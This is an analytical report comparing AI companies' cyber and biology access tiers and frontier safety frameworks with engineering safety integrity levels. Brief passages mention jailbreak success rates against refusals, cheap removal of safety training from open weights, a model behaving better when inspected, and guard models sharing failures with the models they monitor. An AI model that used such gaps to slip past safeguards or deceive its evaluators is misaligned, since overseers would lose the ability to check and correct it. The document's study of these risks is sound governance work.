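AI companies already adjust many of their safeguards to the user. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic made access controls the first of four layers of protection. It planned to assess how trustworthy partners were and how beneficial their use was, and to relax the standard safeguards for those who passed. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

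Computer security is the most developed case, because the skills that help a defender find and repair a flaw also help a criminal exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work for this reason. Security professionals can apply for fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

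| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and writing the tools for it | The same for critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
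| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants must also provide more evidence for each higher tier. For Defense Access, they verify their identity and describe their work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must, among other things, prove that the company has a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review every organisation together, and applicants must show what they cannot do in the tier below. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference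 and physical damage, among other activities.

The limits on the number of users reduce the chance that a criminal gets in through a user's account. If criminals take over 1 approved account in 1,000 each year, an organisation with 25 users has a 2.5 percent chance of losing at least one that year. With 75 users the chance is 7 percent, and with 1,000 it is 63 percent.

Anthropic listed its grounds for refusing an organisation in a slightly earlier version of the same page. It considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can therefore refuse an honest security firm.

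### OpenAI's tiers for security and biology

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, and introduced its two tiers on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks. Many defenders had been complaining that the leading models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

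What a user gets depends on the model as well as the tier. OpenAI publishes a long table of combinations, and three rows show how it works:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

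A defender with Blue approval can therefore use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals but gets the same Astra as everyone else. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users too, so the grades can change even if the user and the model stay the same.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid account and a physical security key, and pass an identity check. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Approval does not reduce refusals until somebody switches Daybreak on. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, acknowledges that these checks won't prevent all misuse and describes them as an addition to its other safeguards.

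OpenAI also uses the programme to stagger releases. GPT-6 Astra went first to Daybreak customers in September, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported.

For biology research, OpenAI vets organisations rather than individuals. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the research must fit the institution's mission, and the organisation may use the model only for the purposes in its approved application. The organisation must have a named person who watches for insider threats, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's strongest biology model, GPT-Rosalind, requires separate approval, and buying a subscription does not provide access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

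Anthropic has been stricter. Its Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, which leaves researchers in biology and chemistry with the Opus models. Anthropic is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models, and has enrolled at least one participant.

### Separate rules inside the company

An AI company's staff may use models before anyone else does, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers have. Anthropic's Risk Reports must therefore cover a model that it uses only internally if the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models in earlier reports, or if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies a model with such increased risks between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

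These rules cover uses that customer access tiers miss. A developer could sell an agent with every safeguard in place while using a less restricted copy to write the training code for the next model.

### What the access tiers leave out

Access tiers, like industrial grades, apply stricter conditions where more could go wrong. OpenAI's table combines the model's strength with the kind of work, much as medical regulators combine a patient's condition with how a program's output is used.

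Anthropic also considers who stands between the model and the person it affects. A security firm may apply to run a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and review everything the customer receives. It may also apply to sell a defensive product if customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Each service or product needs its own approval, just as each intended use of a medical program needs its own category.

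The main difference is that these programmes grade the danger that a user has bad intentions or loses control of an account, and they cover honest mistakes much less. Suppose a team with Specialized Access runs 500 authorised tests a year on a power grid's control system, and 1 test in 1,000 accidentally cuts off a town. The town would lose power once every two years on average, even though everyone involved had passed the vetting. A grid engineer would first ask how often a test is allowed to cause physical damage by accident, and what barrier would stop the test in time. Anthropic prohibits physical damage, but its published entry conditions don't set a limit on accidents or require such a barrier.

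The hospital and the reactor in the worked example might not need an access tier, since neither needs help with hacking or biological research. Checking the hospital's identity would not show whether the agent calculates doses correctly.

Applicants also vouch for many of their own security measures. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, but this mostly establishes who the applicant is and what it does. However, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access as soon as it sees misuse, which is much harder for the maker of a pump already in a hospital.

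### A proposal for access tiers set by regulators

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (September 2026), Toh and Jain, who work with the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, propose that independent public bodies decide who may use which AI systems. They argue that existing frameworks specify what developers must do as models improve, but give little guidance on who should have the resulting abilities.

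| Tier | Intended for | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Anonymous use and downloadable weights are acceptable |
| 2. Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability |
| 3. Frontier | Vetted organisations, for example in defence, aviation or finance | No public weights; every use is logged and access can end at any time |

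Each system gets a tier on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combined measure of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four decides:

T = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety).

The agent in the worked example is a frontier model, so it scores 3 for capability and is in tier 3 in all five uses. Requiring an operator to approve each change to the reactor would lower its autonomy score but not its tier. A much simpler AI system that only prepared speed restrictions could also be in tier 3, because it would operate in critical infrastructure.

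Use can therefore raise a system's tier but never lower it. This prevents a developer from escaping the rules by calling a powerful model a teaching aid, a loophole that is the main weakness of grading medical software by intended use. But the tier also stays the same when a safeguard such as a trip or a valve reduces the risk. Toh and Jain partly make up for this by allowing wider access within a tier for systems with better evidence of safety.

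They also define the permitted breadth of access as the widest that keeps expected risk below a limit the regulator sets. This limit is close to a tolerable risk, but they suggest no value for it and no way to estimate the expected risk. Their formula is also unclear because it uses one symbol for both purpose and safety, although more evidence of safety should widen access and a more dangerous purpose should narrow it.

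Toh and Jain's strongest evidence concerns published weights. In an experiment they cite, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can no longer monitor it, correct it or withdraw access. Toh and Jain accept that weights will sometimes leak, that some developers will publish theirs anyway, and that restricting the strongest models concentrates power in fewer hands. They expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to stop it.

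## Where capability thresholds match integrity levels and where they differ

This table compares the main schemes now in use by what they grade, what sets the grade, what the grade requires and who checks the result.

| Scheme | What it grades | What sets the grade | What the grade requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants (IEC 61511) | A safety function | The gap between actual and tolerable accident frequency | A limit on failures, fault-tolerant hardware, rigorous development | Someone independent of the project |
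| Railways (EN 50126, 50129, 50716) | An electronic function | Its share of a tolerable hazard rate | A limit on failures, and software techniques from a table | An assessor independent of the developers |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | A safety goal and the parts that achieve it | Severity, exposure and controllability | Development methods and limits on hardware failures | At ASIL D, another department or organisation |
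| Medical software (IEC 62304) | A program or part of one | The worst injury if the software fails, after outside protections | Documented development steps | The manufacturer, with regulators reviewing many devices |
| FDA documentation levels | A device's software | A probable risk of death or serious injury, before any safeguards | More or less documentation | The FDA |
| Medical programs (IMDRF) | An intended use | The patient's condition and the use of the output | Nothing binding | National regulators, under their own rules |
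| Military systems (MIL-STD-882E) | A software function | Severity and the software's authority | Depth of analysis and testing | The programme manager, or whoever formally accepts the risk |
| AI in safety functions (TR 5469) | An AI technology in a given role | Its influence on safety, and how well known methods cover it | Existing standards or extra methods, if adequate ones exist | Nobody, since it is only guidance |
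| Industrial security (IEC 62443) | A zone of a control system | The attacker it must withstand | Security measures | The owner or an inspector |
| Anthropic | A model, and for sabotage also its use | Tested or expected capability | Safeguards and a published argument about the risk | The chief executive and one other officer, sometimes with outside review |
| OpenAI | A model | Tested capability | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | An internal group advises and the chief executive decides |
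| Google DeepMind | A model | Tested capability and expected harm | A recommended security level, and a safety case before release | An internal governance body |
| Company access tiers | A user and a kind of work | The danger of the work and the evidence about the user | Identity checks, account security, limits on use | The company, sometimes with the US government |
| EU AI Act | A use, or a general-purpose model | Lists of uses, or computing power used in training | Duties that rise with the class | National authorities and the European Commission |
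| EU Code of Practice | A model | Tiers that the provider defines | Safeguards that the provider outlines, and a report | The provider, whom the Commission can overrule |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing of its own | The developer's thresholds | Keeping to the published framework | The state attorney general |

### The case for likeness

In both kinds of scheme, work should become stricter as the possible harm grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of the AI rules as "if-then commitments", in which the developer must respond in a specific way if a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. Integrity levels follow the same pattern. If a tank's safety trip must cut risk 500-fold, its engineers must follow the rules for SIL 2. Both approaches let people agree on the response before a deadline gives them a reason to do less.

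Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, call Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels a "potential analogue" of SILs in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They note that SILs usually rest on industry standards, whereas the AI levels grew out of voluntary commitments, and they want standards for the separate hazards within each AI level. Under such a standard, every developer might have to run the same tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons and produce the same kind of evidence that its classifiers work. They recommend this despite acknowledging long-standing reservations about SILs. The comparison takes up only one paragraph of their paper, and it is weaker when examined in detail.

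### A function in a known use, a model in any use

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. "Upstream" safety concerns a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use, and asks for example whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The paper shows why the setting matters with the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk may be the maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. The AI agent graded in five uses likewise needed anything from SIL 4 to no SIL.

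In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software separately, because software has no hazards until it controls something. They also explain why parts of ordinary safety engineering fail for AI. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly describe its surroundings, analyse its hazards or set safety requirements without knowing how it will be used. Specifying how software works and verifying that it works that way require understanding it in detail, which is rarely possible for anything that learned its behaviour. A neural network that only detects pedestrians has a known use, but its workings are still hard to understand in detail.

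When chip makers don't know how a chip will be used, they assume a use. McDermid and colleagues see some similarity to the testing of AI models, but they have found this approach difficult even for simple parts. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that car makers could fit at every wheel, only at the rear, or in a mixture of positions. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

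They suggest that model developers could instead describe the general ways a model goes wrong, such as performing badly when conditions differ from its training data. A car maker would then work out whether, say, the change from French to German road signs could send the car on a dangerous path. They call this idea speculative. Bloomfield and Rushby propose working through the full engineering process for a few representative uses.

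Either approach would add a downstream assessment without replacing the upstream one. A maritime regulator can judge an AI system that plans a ship's voyage, but it lacks the powers and staff to deal with one model disrupting the booking systems for ships, trains and aircraft at once. McDermid and colleagues would give that task to a national AI regulator.

### A target for a safeguard, a finding about a danger

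A SIL limits how often a safety function may fail, so a product that meets SIL 3 is more dependable than one that meets SIL 1. A capability threshold describes what a model could do without safeguards, so a model at OpenAI's Critical level is more dangerous than one at High. In the petrol depot example, the capability corresponds to the petrol, and the SIL applies to the trip. Anthropic's ASL-3 is closer to a SIL than Google DeepMind's levels are because it describes protections, but it sets no failure rate for them.

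A tolerable failure rate for safeguards is easy to calculate. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon, each tries once, and the developer tolerates one success in ten years. The safeguards can then fail on at most 1 attempt in 10,000, which is the strict end of SIL 3. In OpenAI's test of forbidden cyber requests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of those that used jailbreaks, which would be in the range for SIL 1. Even this comparison overstates the safeguards' reliability, because people can keep trying new jailbreaks. A useful target would therefore have to limit the chance that a determined person ever gets past all the safeguards together.

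McDermid and colleagues note that failure targets for safety-critical systems can be one in a million operations or lower, while jailbreaks of AI models often succeed in tens of percent of attempts. They add that whether this is unacceptable depends on the use. For example, a jailbreak that produces a rude poem matters much less than one that produces a working virus.

### Tolerable risk and capability

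Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those for decisions. They regard government regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

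Suppose a regulator tolerates one extra biological attack in 1,000 years, and 50 people a year would seriously attempt one with a model's help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 50 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. The developer would then have to find the test score that corresponds to an increase of that size, but no data link test scores to the chance of a successful attack. The calculation can still show that a threshold is far too lax, so it can usefully inform the decision without determining it.

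Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) attempt this translation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtract the same figure for a world without AI. They adjust the result by an access factor, which is 1 for a public interface, lower for vetted users, and potentially higher for published weights. The same model can therefore pose different risks under different access rules, just as the same function can have different SILs in different plants.

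A cyberattack succeeds only if every necessary phase does, so small gains in each phase multiply. If an attack has five phases and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If AI raises each phase to 70 percent, the whole attack succeeds about 17 percent of the time, more than five times as often.

The starting figures are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate the world's annual harm from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised this harm by 1 percent would add $5 billion a year, with a range from $1 billion to $10 billion. The same increase applied to the losses people reported to the FBI in 2024 would add only $166 million. Anterola and colleagues chose the access factors and success rates as illustrative guesses, and they conclude that the evidence for biology is too thin to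 support any figure.

They also found that the companies use different kinds of criteria for their cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm a model adds, while OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford, compared five AI companies' frameworks with general risk management standards such as ISO 31000. Organisations that follow those standards decide early how they will measure consequences and likelihood. The AI frameworks connected their thresholds to both only implicitly and seldom justified them. It was also unclear whether a company's tiers represented the same level of risk for different dangers. OpenAI, for example, uses the label High for both biological weapons and AI self-improvement,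 but has not shown that the two are equally risky.

The companies also had practices that the general standards mostly lack, including quick tests that trigger deeper ones, stress tests by outsiders and staged releases. The study used 2025 versions of the frameworks and did not focus on the standards that define integrity levels, so its evidence is stronger on missing risk criteria than on SILs.

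Vague wording also makes thresholds hard to enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right danger but gives enforcers no number to apply consistently. Like AI capability thresholds, some safety standards leave out the probability of failure. Medical software makers assume that their program will fail, and the American military standard replaces the probability with how much control the software has. But these schemes still start from a particular device or vehicle and the harm it could do to particular people.

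### Accidents and misuse

Bloomfield and Rushby define safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security in terms of the harm the surroundings may do to the system. Using a model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers fits neither definition well, because the model may be working exactly as its developer built it to and the victim is a third party. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have usually kept safety cases and security cases separate, and that many engineers would be surprised by the phrase "national security safety case", which AI researchers have used.

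Safety engineers can account for attackers by agreeing on the strongest attack a system must withstand, just as the designers of a nuclear plant agree on the largest earthquake it must survive. Like RAND's grading of security by attacker, this approach does not require estimating how often attacks will happen.

A model with harmful goals of its own is harder to compare with the systems that integrity levels cover, because it might interfere with its own assessment. Unlike a valve, it could behave better when it is being inspected.

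The AI schemes also neglect ordinary mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby objected that the commitments 16 developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit concentrated on malicious users of hypothetical future systems, although imperfect AI can do serious harm without a malicious user. If a model answered a billion questions a day and one answer in 10 million contained a mistake that injured somebody, the model would injure 100 people a day without reaching any of the capability thresholds.

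### Before design and after training

A plant's engineers know that a trip needs SIL 2 before they choose the valve, so the level shapes the design. AI developers discover much of what a model can do by training and then testing it. Feakins and colleagues consider this a serious departure from safety engineering. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. Many papers on AI safety cases instead argue that a model is safe to release because tests on the finished model found nothing wrong.

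They would include earlier choices in the argument, such as which data to leave out so that the model learns less about weapons, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes less of the model's reasoning visible. They also oppose writing a separate safety case for each stage of development, because a decision at one stage affects the others.

Developers have since addressed part of this criticism. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for safety documentation before a training run may continue, and Anthropic's automated research threshold counts progress that the company expects but has not yet observed. Developers still usually determine whether a model has reached a threshold after training it. If a company discovers a Critical capability in a finished model, it has to build protections around a model that it already has and that others may want to steal.

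### Combining parts

Car makers can split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts, and process plants may claim only limited risk reduction from an ordinary alarm. AI companies also use several layers of safeguards, but their frameworks have no comparable rule for how much protection two layers provide together.

Suppose a model's refusals and a separate classifier each miss 5 dangerous requests in 100. If the misses are independent, 1 dangerous request in 400 gets past both. If half the requests that get past the refusals also get past the classifier, 1 in 40 gets past both. A developer who reports only the two separate miss rates has not shown which figure is closer to the truth.

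McDermid and colleagues expect shared failures to be a particular problem when one AI model guards another, for example if a company builds the guard by adapting the model it is meant to monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a simple, well-tested guard wherever checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a program that rejects any drug dose above a fixed limit.

Capabilities can also combine across models. One model might plan an attack well but write poor code, while another writes good code but plans poorly. Each could stay below a cyber threshold even though an attacker using both would have capabilities above it.

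### Technique lists and open arguments

The railway tables list the techniques developers should use, while Anthropic now plans to argue that the risk from future models is low. Industry uses both approaches. Britain introduced safety cases, which are arguments of this kind, for nuclear power in 1965, and railway suppliers must write them as well as follow the tables. Feakins and colleagues reject a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is meant to fit the particular system.

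They also criticise an AI template for supporting the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. For example, Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete any of 13 realistic attacks, but somebody still has to explain what that implies about how much the model could help an attacker.

Lists of required techniques have a better record in aviation than critics of integrity levels might suggest. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its engineers failed to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to flawed requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor. This record is good evidence that aviation's methods for checking software work, although it cannot show how much each technique contributes.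 The methods need a specification to check the software against, and a general-purpose model has none.

### Who decides

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, governments define how much risk is acceptable and companies must prove that they stay within it. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that serious damage to the reactor core would happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radiation less than once in a million years. British operators have more freedom in how they make their case, but the regulator can withhold or revoke their licence. AI companies set their own limits and voluntarily let governments test their models, which Behrens and Özcan call "an inversion" of normal practice.

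The study describes company policies as of October 2024. Since then, the European Commission has gained the power to restrict a model, and California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. The contrast with nuclear power is also sharper than the contrast with some industries that use integrity levels, because a car maker's own staff can assess an ASIL D system if they work in another department, and medical device manufacturers choose their own software class.

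McDermid and colleagues observe that in most safety-critical industries, reviewers are more independent when the potential harm is greater. The AI frameworks hardly increase reviewers' independence at higher thresholds. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive makes the final decision at both the High and Critical thresholds.

### Harm with no known limit

Engineers can usually put an upper limit on the harm an accident could do. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that frontier AI has no such limit. A bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, whereas leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction. Developers also guard mainly against dangers that somebody has already thought of. None of the five frameworks reviewed in the essay, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, stated how much risk the company would accept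 after applying its safeguards. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that presents only the authors' own views.

Infinite severity is a problem for any scheme that multiplies severity by probability. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that severity would appear to be infinite if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They reply with the British rule that the owner may stop reducing a risk when the next measure would cost grossly more than it gains. That rule works only if the harm has a finite value, because even the smallest reduction in the probability of an infinite harm would be worth any cost, and the owner could never stop reducing the risk.

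A limit on probability alone avoids the multiplication. HSE's figures apply to one person's chance of dying in a year, and an event that killed everybody would give each person a risk equal to the event's probability. HSE's upper limit for the public would therefore rule out extinction risks above 1 in 10,000 a year, and the owner would have to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk until it fell below 1 in a million a year. Even these limits are probably too lenient, because under them a risk of everyone dying together is no worse than the same risk to each person from unrelated causes, and people who would have been born later don't count.

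Nuclear engineers cannot plan for every possible accident, so they choose the worst credible events and design for those. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying this for AI but doubt that anyone could easily list enough events. Engineers can also underestimate the worst event, as they did at Fukushima, where the 2011 tsunami was much higher than the plant's defences.

Collman and colleagues still want each company to make a numerical estimate of the total risk, including dangers it has not identified, and to stop if the risk exceeds the benefits. An honest guess would be better than no estimate, but it could not support a claim like the one behind a SIL. If one expert puts the chance of an unknown catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, no test available today would settle the disagreement. The objection therefore does not rule out grading for harms that people can bound, such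 as damage to one power grid. For loss of control over a very capable model, a grade can direct effort towards the danger, but it cannot show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

### Immaturity and technology

AI companies published the first of these frameworks only in 2023, so some of the differences may disappear as the field matures. Others come from how the models work and what they are for.

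| Difference | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes the final decision | Immaturity | A government could appoint outside assessors for today's models |
| No stated tolerable risk | Immaturity | A regulator could choose a figure now, though comparing a model with it would remain difficult |
| No failure target for safeguards | Mostly immaturity | Developers could set and test one, but attackers adapt |
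| No rule for combining safeguards | Mostly immaturity | Developers could measure how often layers fail together, but attackers look for shared weaknesses |
| Arguments in place of technique lists | Both | Good techniques may emerge, but a learned model has no full specification to check |
| Capabilities found after training | Technology | Developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn |
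| A model graded for any use | Technology | Customers choose the uses after the developer has finished |
| Misuse as well as accidents | Technology | A general skill helps whoever has access to it |

History supports the first two rows. Behrens and Özcan note that several industries adopted risk thresholds surprisingly late, often after a disaster. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed. AI companies are not unusual in lacking agreed limits at this stage, but that does not justify waiting for a disaster before setting them.

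*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts problems into three groups: those that lack a scientific answer, practices that conflict with established risk management, and failures to do what people already agree on. More research would help most with the first group, but it would do little about a company that reviews its own work when an independent reviewer is available.

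Some of the technological differences do not apply to every AI system. If a hospital restricts an agent to calculating drug doses, the agent's use is known and the hospital's engineers can analyse the hazards in the normal way. Checking the agent itself would still be difficult.
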